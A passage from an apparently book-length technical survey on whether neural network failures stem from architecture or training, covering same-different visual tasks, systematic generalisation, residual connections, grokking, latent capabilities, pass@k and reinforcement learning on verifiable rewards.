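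Wei also trained five other designs on the same grid: three small transformers with different position encodings or none, a state-space model, and a network that processes each cell separately. Wei reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly, but when they had to run repeatedly on their own output, their accuracy fell to zero on factors longer than those in training.

The automaton has an easier task than the transformer that Bai and colleagues trained. In Wei's version, the program that prepares the grid pairs each digit of one factor with each digit of the other, so the grid already contains all the partial products, whereas the transformer had to learn which digits to pair. The automaton's training is also more informative because it provides the correct next grid after every step, which is closer to training with worked steps than to training on answers alone.

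Wei's claim that the other designs predict single steps perfectly can't be right for all five. Outside the left column, a cell's next value is the current value of its upper-right neighbour. A network that processes each cell separately has no access to that value. A transformer without position information has a similar problem if all cells can attend to one another, because it must give the same output for any two cells with the same value. High single-step scores also would not mean much, because the grid has already stopped changing in about three quarters of the training examples, and a network can get those right by copying its input.

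The two papers also address different questions. Wei considers a rule that works at every length, where numerical precision alone can limit transformers, as *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* proves for low-precision arithmetic. Bai and colleagues study four-digit multiplication, and Wei accepts that transformers have enough capacity for multiplication at a fixed length. The three recipes that Bai and colleagues tested used the same architecture and the same line of digits, and two succeeded, so the mismatch that Wei describes may make training harder but can't by itself explain why ordinary training failed.

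Wei's claims about layout and number of steps are better supported. The results with padding and blanks show how much the arrangement of the digits matters, even for transformers. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), transformers generalised best to longer products when they wrote out worked steps and had position labels that matched corresponding digits. Without worked steps, none generalised, even to new problems of the lengths used in training.

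The comparison of designs is less convincing, because Wei tested each rival at only one size. In Wei's results, an automaton with only 81 parameters learned the general rule from just three of ten random starts, so a few failed runs would have wrongly suggested that it could not learn the rule.

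## Failures blamed on the architecture, and what happened when the training changed

In several well-known debates, researchers blamed a design for the failures of trained networks, as someone might have blamed the design of Wei's automaton after a few bad runs. Others later trained the same design differently, and in some cases it succeeded.

### Same or different

The main example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people, ducklings and bees can all do. Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, seemed unable to learn it. A convolutional layer multiplies every small patch of an image by the same grid of weights, called a filter. The network has several of these layers in sequence, followed by fully connected layers that combine the results from the whole image into an answer.

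Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on each of 23 puzzles made of simple black outlines, using a million training pictures per puzzle. Accuracy was lower on puzzles about sameness than on those about position, such as whether one shape lies inside another. In the hardest puzzle, the second shape may be a mirror image of the first. People learn this puzzle from about six examples. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, report that even the best network was not significantly above chance on it after a million training pictures.

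The puzzles also differed in how their pictures looked, so Kim and colleagues made a second set in which each picture contained two small random patterns of black and white squares. They could ask two questions about the same picture: whether the patterns were the same, and whether they lay side by side or one above the other. For each setting, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starts, on 20 million pictures each. All of them learned to judge position almost immediately. Accuracy on sameness either jumped suddenly or stayed at 50% to the end. When the patterns could lie anywhere in a square more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the networks stayed at 50%.

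Kim and colleagues hypothesized that the networks learn filters that subtract one region of the picture from another, so that identical patterns cancel out. Each filter works for only one relative position of the two patterns, so a network needs a great many. Enlarging the square from 60 to 180 pixels raises the number of relative positions about tenfold. Ricci and colleagues drew a conclusion about the design, that visual relations can quickly exceed the representational capacity of feedforward networks (networks without loops).

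Kim and colleagues' own results suggest that training was at least partly responsible. Wherever even one of the ten runs succeeded, suitable weights exist, and the failed runs didn't find them. Larger networks were more accurate when they learned the task, but they more often failed to start learning. A lack of capacity can't explain the additional failures of networks with more units per layer, because such a network can compute everything the smaller one can by giving the extra units outgoing weights of zero. They also argued from the first experiment that badly chosen settings were not to blame, but the nine networks differed only in their layers and filters. All nine used the same optimiser, learning rate (the basic step size) and method of drawing the starting weights.

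Sameness may be hard to learn for the same reason as parity. If each pattern were a single black or white square, "different" would be the exclusive-or of the two squares. In larger random patterns, the colour of any one square also carries no information about the answer, so a network's accuracy doesn't improve until it compares the right pairs of squares. That would fit the sudden jumps in accuracy.

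### The view that better training would not help

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that had already learned to classify photographs, and trained it further on 28,000 pictures. It reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles. They also argued that slow learning does not show that a network lacks a mechanism such as attention. A task can be hard to learn for many reasons, and people come to these puzzles with a lifetime of visual experience.

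Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, objected that the test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures. A network that has grasped sameness should also recognise it in other kinds of shape, so they drew nine new types. Their score was the probability that a network rates a random "same" picture higher than a random "different" one, so 0.5 is chance. After training on the original outlines, ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new outlines, but 0.7 or less on four of the nine new types: filled shapes, coloured shapes, arrows and "lines" made of joined open squares.

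Puebla and Bowers then added more types of shape and a second task about position to the training, and also tried networks that receive the two shapes separately. After training on all ten types and both tasks, the networks still scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on one of four further types, and 0.7 or less on the other three. Puebla and Bowers concluded that same-different relations are beyond current deep convolutional networks and that some symbolic machinery may be necessary.

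In 2021, Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* reported that Puebla and Chaz Firestone, who studies visual cognition, thought neither more data nor cleverer training would supply the missing ability. Funke urged caution about such claims, and Adam Santoro of DeepMind pointed out that networks can in principle approximate any function. That theorem leaves the size of the network open, so it could not settle whether a particular convolutional network could learn the ability, but training that network differently might.

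### The same pictures and another learning algorithm

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, went back to the small networks of 2018, with two, four and six convolutional layers. They used the original outlines and Puebla and Bowers' nine other types, and treated each type as a task t with its own loss L_t. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that minimise

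Σ_t L_t(φ).

Meta-learning, in the version they used, looks for starting weights θ from which one step of gradient descent leads to good weights for each task. It minimises

Σ_t L_t(φ_t), where φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ)

and α is the size of the step.

Ordinary training and meta-learning can favour very different weights. For example, consider a model with a single weight w and two tasks whose losses are w² and 4(w − 1)². Ordinary training settles at w = 0.8, where the losses add up to 0.8. Meta-learning with a step size of α = 0.1 settles at w = 0.2, where they add up to 2.6. But one gradient step from 0.2 moves the weight to 0.16 for the first task and 0.84 for the second, which reduces the total loss to 0.13, compared with 0.42 after one step from 0.8.

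Gupta and colleagues trained in episodes. Each episode used four to ten labelled pictures of one type to determine the step and three more pictures to measure the loss after it. The program then adjusted θ to reduce that loss. For ordinary training, the researchers pooled the pictures from all the episodes, so both methods had the same data.

With ordinary training, average accuracy on new pictures of the familiar types was about 50% at all three depths, except that the two-layer network reached 99% on one type and 80% on another. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten types, while the two-layer network was still at chance on most of them. Gupta and colleagues then left each type out of training in turn and tested the six-layer network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher except on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes (where the second shape may be a cut-up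 version of the first). Lines were the hardest, but the network was consistently above chance on them.

They suggest that meta-learning favours abstraction because a feature such as a particular angle may help with the pictures that determine the step but is unlikely to help with the next three pictures, whereas sameness helps with both sets.

The test on left-out types was easier than Puebla and Bowers' test because the meta-trained network could update its weights in one step, using a few labelled pictures of the new type, before it answered. Puebla and Bowers' networks had no such practice. The experiment shows that the six-layer design has suitable weights for each familiar type, which is enough to classify the ordinarily trained network's failure on each of these types as a limit of the trained instance. It doesn't show that one fixed set of weights handles them all, because the step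 produces different weights φ_t for each type.

It is less clear whether only meta-learning could have found such weights. The learning rate was 0.001 in ordinary training and 0.0001 for the main updates in meta-learning, so the algorithm was not quite the only difference. If the episode sizes were equally common, the training set had about 100,000 pictures in total, a tenth of the number Kim and colleagues used for each puzzle.

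### The same design after pretraining

Another way to change the training is to start from different weights. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image. Some networks started from random weights and others from the weights of CLIP, a system that had learned to match images with captions. They then trained all the networks on 6,400 pictures, each with two closed outlines, or "squiggles".

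When training started from random weights, both designs stayed at chance on new squiggles, even though the researchers tried 30 combinations of learning rate, schedule and optimiser for each. When it started from the CLIP weights, ResNet-50 got 97.7% right and the vision transformer 99.6%. Without further training, these two models averaged 83.9% and 97.8% respectively on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. This last test is stricter than Gupta and colleagues' because the weights stay fixed.

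| Design | Ordinary training from random weights | Other training |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | Chance on most shape types | Chance on most shape types (meta-learning) |
| Six convolutional layers | Chance | Almost perfect (meta-learning) |
| ResNet-50 | Chance | 97.7% (CLIP weights) |
| Vision transformer | Chance | 99.6% (CLIP weights) |

The table gives results on new pictures of familiar types, and the upper two rows use different pictures from the lower two. Four very different designs failed with ordinary training from random weights. A researcher who varied only the design would have seen only failures and might have suspected a limit of neural networks in general, even though all four designs had been trained the same way.

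The training pictures mattered as well. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained the networks on photographs instead of squiggles, both CLIP networks were perfect or nearly so on new photographs, but at chance on squiggles. A network can compare photographs by colour and texture, so it doesn't have to learn to compare shapes. The random seed also had an effect, as one of five vision transformers trained on squiggles did much worse than the rest on other kinds of object.

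As of 2025, the general claim that convolutional networks can't learn sameness is wrong, but it is still unknown whether a small one can judge sameness for every kind of shape with one fixed set of weights.

### Copying a digit that was always zero

Puebla and Bowers require a network to extend a relation to unfamiliar material, and Marcus (2001) had set a similar requirement in *Relations between Variables*. Marcus trained a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers that all ended in 0. People who see 1010 become 1010 and 0100 become 0100 expect 1111 to become 1111, but the network generally output 1110.

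This follows from how gradient descent changes the weights. The slope for a weight leaving an input unit has that unit's value as a factor, as in the formula for w_ji in the exclusive-or example. If the value is 0 in every training example, the slope is always zero and the weight never changes. Gradient descent changes the weights leading into an output unit according to that unit's own error, so learning to copy the first three inputs does not teach the network to copy the fourth. The correct fourth output was always 0 in training, so the network learned to output 0 there.

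Marcus accepts that the design can express copying, since four connections with a weight of 1 are enough. His claim is about what this design learns with back-propagation, the usual method of computing the slopes, and he allows that another learning algorithm might do better. He also notes that 1110 is a mathematically legitimate inference, since it fits all the examples. The network that learned "or" from three of the four exclusive-or inputs failed in a similar way.

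A small design change removes this failure. If all four digits share a single weight w, training on the first three sets w to 1, so the network copies the fourth digit too. Convolutional filters and transformers share weights between positions in a similar way. However, the network can then no longer learn to copy three digits and always output 0 for the fourth, even if that is the actual task.

The input encoding also matters. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects, where the network must decide whether both pairs show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). Research from 2023 found that networks trained by ordinary back-propagation can generalise on this task if the representation of each object is spread over many units. A new object then activates units that were already used in training, so the weights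 on those units are no longer stuck at their starting values. Marcus's argument concerns tasks where every new input needs a new output, so this result, from a task with only two possible answers, does not contradict it.

### Recombining known words

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general argument about networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. It has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Human thought is full of such pairs, a property that they call systematicity.
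2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of how the mind is built has to explain it and not merely allow for it.
3. A system that builds thoughts out of symbols explains it. The two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order, and a system that can arrange them in one way can arrange them in the other.
4. A network consists only of units and connections. It can have a unit that stands for John loving Mary without having one for Mary loving John.
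5. The network design therefore does not explain systematicity. If someone wires a network so that it does build thoughts from parts, it implements a symbolic system, and the explanation lies in that system.

The conclusion is about explanation, but it also encouraged doubts about what networks can do. Ricci and colleagues, for example, cite it for the claim that feedforward networks have difficulty representing things with a combinatorial structure.

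Early experiments seemed to confirm these doubts. In 2018, Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, the benchmark of commands such as "jump twice", and tested recurrent networks on it. When the training set was a large random sample of the commands, the best networks got more than 99% of the remaining ones right. In another test, the training set included "jump" only on its own, but included other verbs in many combinations. The best network got only about 1% of the new combinations with "jump" right.

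As with Marcus's example, the training data do not determine the answer. A rule that "twice" works for every verb except "jump" would fit them equally well. People reject this rule because they expect words to combine in regular ways, but ordinary training on SCAN did not give the networks a comparable bias.

Lake and Baroni later trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights to acquire this ability, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). In each training episode, the network read a few examples from an invented language and then had to translate new commands. The words changed meaning between episodes, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to infer them from the examples and combine them. It received the examples as part of its input, so its weights did not change within an episode, unlike those in Gupta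 and colleagues' method.

On new languages, the network and a group of human volunteers both gave the systematic answer about four times out of five. Some of the network's errors arose because Lake and Baroni had trained it to imitate typical human mistakes. A network trained in this way got fewer than 1% of commands wrong on the SCAN test with "jump", but it got every command wrong on the test with longer action sequences than any in training.

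### Can a network be systematic, or must it be?

In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin had already replied to an earlier network proposal. They argued that the design has to make a network systematic, and that showing how a network can be systematic is not enough, because the same design would also allow networks that are not.

This is correct as a point of logic. Lake and Baroni's result shows that at least one θ in Θ recombines words systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn's second step requires a design in which every θ does so, or at least every θ that a mind could plausibly end up with. Such designs exist for limited tasks. For example, the copying network with a single shared weight must treat all digits alike, whatever its training. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) cites several studies in which explicit constraints on a network's operations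 guarantee that it can generalise to new combinations.

The demand is also hard for symbolic systems to meet. A programmer can write a grammar that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John", so using symbols doesn't guarantee that a system will accept both sentences unless its rules must also apply to all names. A defender of symbols may reply that such general rules are the natural ones, but a defender of networks may say the same of the weights that training finds.

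The training recipe explains why Lake and Baroni's trained networks are systematic, although the design alone does not. In their episodes, an unsystematic network gets most new commands wrong and has a high loss, so gradient descent moves away from such weights. Whether this explains human systematicity depends on whether children's experience exerts similar pressure, which the experiment did not test. The program that generated the languages produced only systematic ones, so the regularity was in the training data from the start.

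The difference between "can" and "must" matters for untested inputs. A constraint built into the design covers every input it applies to, whereas an ability learned in training may extend only to the kinds of novelty that the training included, as the failure on longer sequences suggests. But a constraint suits a task only if the task is regular. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* emphasises cases where it is not, such as rankings in which A usually, but not always, beats C if A beats B and B beats C. A network for such a task has to learn both the rule and the exceptions, and how networks do this is still a research question in 2026.

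### Deep networks that trained worse than shallow ones

A design can also make training difficult even when it can represent every solution that matters. In *Deep residual learning for image recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers on a large collection of photographs. The deeper network had the higher error, even on the training photographs, so overfitting was not the cause.

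The deeper network could have matched the shallower one, because inserting 16 layers that pass on their input unchanged among the 18 trained layers gives a network that computes the same function. A rectified linear layer can copy its input exactly with a weight of 1 from each unit to its counterpart and zero elsewhere, since that input comes from another such layer and contains no negative numbers. Training therefore missed a solution with a lower training loss.

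He and colleagues then changed the design. If F(x) is what a small group of layers computes from its input x, the group now outputs

x + F(x).

The added path is a residual connection. To copy the input, the layers only have to make F(x) zero, rather than form a precise pattern of ones in their weights. Without these connections, the 34-layer network had a higher error on new pictures than the 18-layer one, 28.5% compared with 27.9%. With them, the 34-layer network's error was 25.0%, and the 18-layer network's was still 27.9%. The connections He and colleagues used in this comparison have no weights of their own.

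Transformers now routinely use residual connections, and researchers are still looking for similar aids. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, proposes "Canon layers", which add a weighted sum of a few neighbouring tokens' vectors to each token's vector. He tested them on an artificial task in which the network must follow a chain of links without writing down the intermediate steps. A network with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, could follow only one link without Canon layers but four with them. Allen-Zhu attributes the gains partly to easier learning. The comparison alone doesn't show this, because the extra layers also change which functions the network can express.

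### Comparisons between designs

Researchers often train two designs on the same data and credit the better result to the better design. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with long sequences, state-space models did far better than transformers when both started from random weights. In *Never Train from Scratch* (2023), Amos, Berant and Gupta first trained the networks to fill in hidden parts of the task's own input sequences, using no outside data, before training them on the task itself. Ordinary transformers then matched S4, a leading state-space model. State-space models also improved, beating the best earlier result on one of the hardest tasks by 20 percentage points, but the large gap between the two families nearly disappeared.

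The original comparison correctly showed which design did better with that training recipe, but it was misleading as evidence that transformers can't connect distant parts of a sequence.

Allen-Zhu describes other problems with such comparisons between designs. In language models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move benchmark accuracy by two to four percentage points, and differences between designs are often no larger. Some abilities do not appear at all at this scale. When given three people's birth years and told that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, every model could only guess the others' birth years, so the test couldn't show which design was better.

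A design may also owe its advantage to a minor component. The state-space model Mamba2 contains a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. When Allen-Zhu removed it, performance fell to that of plain linear attention, so most of the apparent benefit of the state-space mechanism came from the convolution. When all the designs had Canon layers, transformers still reasoned over chains two to four times as long as the linear models could. The linear models had more than enough memory, but according to Allen-Zhu, they failed because small errors in storing and retrieving information accumulated.

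### Stopping before the network generalises

Stopping training too early can also make a network look incapable of something it could learn. Power, Burda and colleagues reported the standard example in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The network saw half of the entries and had to fill in the rest. On modular division, it got almost all the training entries right within a thousand steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on the others.

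Someone who had stopped training after ten thousand steps would have seen a network that had memorised its examples without learning the rule. The network could represent the rule and the training method could find it, but only with more steps. Following the usual advice to stop when performance on held-out examples no longer improves would have led to the wrong conclusion about this network.

This does not mean that every plateau is a sign of hidden progress. Power and colleagues' network had already fitted its training examples, but the ordinarily trained multiplication network had not. Delayed generalisation of this kind is therefore no evidence that longer training would help the multiplication network, although it might.

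Allen-Zhu treats late, unpredictable learning as a sign of poor training data. If a training set contains one-step and three-step reasoning questions but no two-step ones, a model may learn the three-step questions late and unpredictably. Adding questions of intermediate difficulty helps it learn them earlier and more reliably. He attributes most failures at complex reasoning to the data rather than the design. His experiments on artificial tasks support this for some abilities, but they can't show how often it is true of large commercial models, whose training data he did not control.

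### What successes and failures allow one to conclude

When a network succeeds at something its design supposedly could not do, the result refutes that claim only for that design and the standard the network met. Funke and colleagues' network had 50 layers, so its success did not contradict a claim about six-layer networks. Gupta and colleagues' six-layer network did contradict that claim, but only for familiar types of shape. Their two-layer network failed on most types with both learning algorithms. It may be too small, or another way of training it may work.

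More failed runs would not decide between these explanations, but failures are more informative when the training recipes vary more. Tartaglini and colleagues' 30 combinations of settings are good evidence that ordinary adjustments do not make training from random weights succeed. They provide no evidence that starting from CLIP's weights would work, because all 30 combinations started from random weights.

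Successful training may also supply part of the solution. Lake and Baroni's episodes gave the network extensive practice at systematic recombination, and the worked steps that helped with multiplication contained partial products. This help is irrelevant to whether suitable weights exist, but it matters for any claim that a design would discover the rule from the kind of data that people or commercial models receive.

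A design can be a poor choice even if some setting of its weights would work well. The 34-layer network without residual connections was a worse choice than the 18-layer one because training did not find such weights. An engineer choosing a design therefore needs to know how often training succeeds and how much compute it takes when each design is trained with the method that suits it best. Changing the architecture may be the easiest fix even for a failure that better training could have prevented.

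## Abilities that are in the weights but do not show

The training changes that made these designs work all produced new weights. A latent ability doesn't require new weights, because the present ones already support the task and only the way people use the model hides the ability. Unused capacity, by contrast, is what the design could do with different weights.

The exclusive-or network with two hidden threshold units can be given a latent ability by adding an input s to its output unit, so that the unit fires if h₁ − h₂ − s exceeds 0.5. When s is 1, h₁ − h₂ − s never exceeds 0, so the network outputs 0 for every x₁ and x₂. When s is 0, the same weights compute exclusive-or. The tanh network that started training with all weights at zero also gives a constant output, but its capacity for exclusive-or is unused, because no input makes it compute that function.

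Researchers look for latent abilities by changing the prompt, sampling many answers, reading or altering the network's internal states, or fine-tuning briefly. Each of these methods can supply part of the ability it is supposed to reveal.

### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the old philosophical idea that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. They say a model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, without claiming that models have intentions. A model then has the capability to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many questions when it tries. The model is only its architecture and weights. The prompt, the tokenizer and the rule for picking tokens are part of the background conditions.

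A tester can check whether a model is trying to add by changing the numbers, which should change the output, and by rewording the question, which should not. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct by coincidence, and changing 23 to 24 reveals this because the model still outputs 57.

Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time when the question appears under the heading "Arithmetic exam", but otherwise just comments on the numbers. Under the heading, its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording. The model can add by Harding and Sharadin's definition. Its comments don't count against it because they are not attempts at addition. Wrong sums under ordinary prompts wouldn't count against it either, since the definition requires only that the model succeed reliably under some conditions.

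This seems right for a latent ability, but it is little help to users who have never heard of the heading. Harding and Sharadin therefore also define a narrower ability for a particular deployment. Their definition holds fixed everything users can't change and includes only inputs the model could receive there.

The definition needs a limit on what the prompt may contain. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function that turns a question into an input, so a strategy could compute the sum itself and have the model repeat 57. If the question changes to 24 + 34, the strategy sends 58, and the model's answer is still correct. The definition excludes this case because repeating explains the output better than adding does, but a tester who varies only the question would not notice that the model is repeating. Using the same words around every question prevents this problem,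 because a fixed text can't contain all the answers.

Harding and Sharadin also count a chain of thought as a background condition that raises a model's chance of success when it tries. A model that multiplies correctly only when it writes out the steps therefore has the capability to multiply, though perhaps only through that longer computation.

### Changing the prompt

Fine-tuning a model on one task can hide its ability to do another. In 2023, Kotha and colleagues described language models that got worse at some tasks after fine-tuning but recovered when the researchers changed the prompt, for example by translating the question into another language. Translating a question doesn't teach the model how to do the task, so the weights must still have supported the ability.

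Harding and Sharadin interpret training on human preferences in a similar way. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. According to Harding and Sharadin, this makes a model much less likely to try to produce outputs such as hate speech, but hardly affects whether it would succeed if it tried. They point out that the training makes few updates compared with earlier training, penalises large departures from the model's earlier outputs, and is easy to undo with further fine-tuning. This evidence is indirect, and heavier fine-tuning could overwrite an ability completely.

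Harding and Sharadin's definition has trouble with a hypothetical case in which the tuning works so well that no prompt ever produces the behaviour. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment, requiring the model to have some practically available action, meaning one with a reasonable probability, that would lead to success.

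A model can also learn from its prompt. Lake and Baroni's network learned the words of invented languages from examples in its input, while its weights stayed the same. So if a language model succeeds only after reading ten solved problems, the examples may have indicated which task to do, or they may have shown how to do it. One check is to put wrong answers in the examples. If accuracy stays high, the model did not learn the method from the examples.

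### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about some of the people, and then asked about the others. A model could store a fact from a biography yet fail to give it when asked, unless the training text had stated the facts in varied wordings. The models had practised answering questions, so an unfamiliar format does not explain the failure.

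Suppose each biography appears in the training data in only one wording, with the birth date at the end. A model can learn to predict the date from all the text before it. It will then complete the biography correctly, but a question that contains only the name will not provide enough of that text for it to recall the date. If the wording and order vary, the name is the only reliable clue to the date, so training favors a direct link between the two. In the first case the fact is latent in a weak sense, because a prompt can elicit it, but only someone who already has the rest of the biography can write that prompt.

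The reversal curse, also named in 2023, is a failure to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which it was learned. A model that has learned from its training text that Anna's mother is Beth may be unable to name Beth's daughter. The same problem occurs in a simple lookup table where each row holds the scores for the names that could follow a given name. Training on "Anna, then Beth" raises Beth's score in Anna's row. The loss does not depend on Beth's row, so the slopes there are zero and its scores never change, just as Marcus's network never learned to copy the fourth digit. In a transformer, different names share many weights, so the slopes need not be exactly zero, but the loss still measures only predictions made in the order of the text.

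The table has room for both directions, so its failure is a limit of the training. Researchers have reduced the reversal curse in language models by adding reversed text to the training data, and fine-tuning can also restore some backward retrieval. Allen-Zhu and Li studied backward search in a companion paper on how models manipulate stored knowledge.

A model might also find Beth's daughter without new weights by writing out the mother of every person it can name until it reaches Beth. This uses only forward retrieval, but it takes many passes and is practical only for a short list.

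### Succeeding once in many tries

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can receive different answers. A problem counts as solved under pass@k if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a p = 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the chance that at least one of k = 256 independent answers is right is about 92%. A user who asks once still gets a wrong answer 99 times out of 100. Of the 256 answers, only two or three are right on average, and a user who can't recognise them is no better off.

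A high pass@256 is useful if a program can check the answers, as software tests do for code. But the checker then contributes to the result, because it supplies the information needed to pick one answer out of 256, which is up to eight bits.

Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024 tries. This is why Harding and Sharadin require reliability for a model to have an ability. A program that picks every token at random will eventually print any given answer, but it has very few abilities.

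### Reading and altering internal states

A probe can find information that never reaches the output, as Bai and colleagues' probes did with the running sums in multiplication. In the exclusive-or network with the added input s, a probe that computes h₁ − h₂ gives the right answer even when s is 1. But a probe may also do part of the task. If a network computes "or" and "and" in its hidden units and never combines them, the same probe still outputs the exclusive-or, because it does the subtraction itself. A probe with its own hidden units could compute the exclusive-or from the raw inputs. Fitting the same probe to the inputs alone, or to an untrained network, shows how much of the task it can do without anything the network learned in training.

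Altering an internal state tests whether the rest of the network can use that state. Park, Okawa and colleagues did this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) with small diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Each picture showed a single circle, and a list of numbers specified its colour and size. They trained the models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on drawing small blue ones.

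With ordinary inputs, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on networks saved during training. The first, "overprompting", asks for a stronger blue than usual, such as red, green and blue values of (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The second adds or subtracts the components of the internal vectors that represent particular colours or sizes. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

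The alterations to the input only strengthened the request for a colour or size. They might have created the ability if they had contained the picture, but they did not, and they had no success before about 6,000 training steps. The network must therefore have learned to combine smallness with blue by then, even though the ordinary input did not yet produce the combination. Park and colleagues also put the input-reading part of a fully trained network into earlier versions, which then succeeded from about the same point in training. This is weaker evidence of a latent ability because the borrowed part contains weights that the earlier network did not have.

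In a test with photographs of faces, the training pictures included no women with hats. Even after two million training steps, the network did not draw any in response to ordinary inputs, but altering its internal states made it draw them from about 500,000 steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from simple artificial pictures. The classifiers that judged the circles had also learned from the same pictures as the generator, which included no small blue circles.

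More recent work applies such methods to language models, with less clear results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that a model needs for arithmetic reasoning. Removing them greatly reduced its accuracy in mathematics, but adding them to the model as it was before reinforcement learning recovered only a small part of the gain from that training. Either the features are not sufficient, or adding them from outside works less well than when the network produces them itself.

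### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. This method has greatly improved models in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only makes models succeed more often on problems that the base model, the model before this training, could already sometimes solve.

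Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained versions did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its reinforcement-trained version at 128 tries.

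Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If training then raises the success rate to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 25% and pass@256 falls to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

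Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of tries. For 24 of the problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The same was true for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems it had solved, excluding one unclear case. They also measured, for just two problems, how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and concluded that the base model was likely to produce such answers itself. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised success rates however many tries the model was given.

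The training method makes such a result plausible. Common algorithms compare the answers within a group, often of eight, and make those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight are wrong, none is above average and the group has no effect. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has at least one success in about 8% of groups, but a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has one in only about 1 of every 12,500 groups. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learns a new action after a certain number of groups in which that action succeeded. The number can be computed in advance, and it held for different optimisers, learning rates and model sizes.

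*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, presents it as formally proven that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But a language model gives every token some probability, so a correct answer is always possible unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens. In practice, progress depends on how rare correct answers are and whether training on other problems can make them more common.

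Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that it almost never solved before, if their steps also occur in easier problems. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 4.5 million tries. If training on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95%, it succeeds more than one time in five. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities in this way, by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from their earlier training, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

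ProRL, a project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, reported in 2025 that prolonged training does enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models. Each model and its base had eight tries per problem, with a limit on the length of the answer. Yang divided each change in the average success rate into three parts:

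- **Finishing:** the model reaches an answer within the limit more often.
- **Reliability:** the answers that it finishes are correct more often.
- **Reach:** the model solves problems on which the base finished all eight tries and got every one wrong. Yang subtracts the base's successes in the reverse case, to allow for chance.

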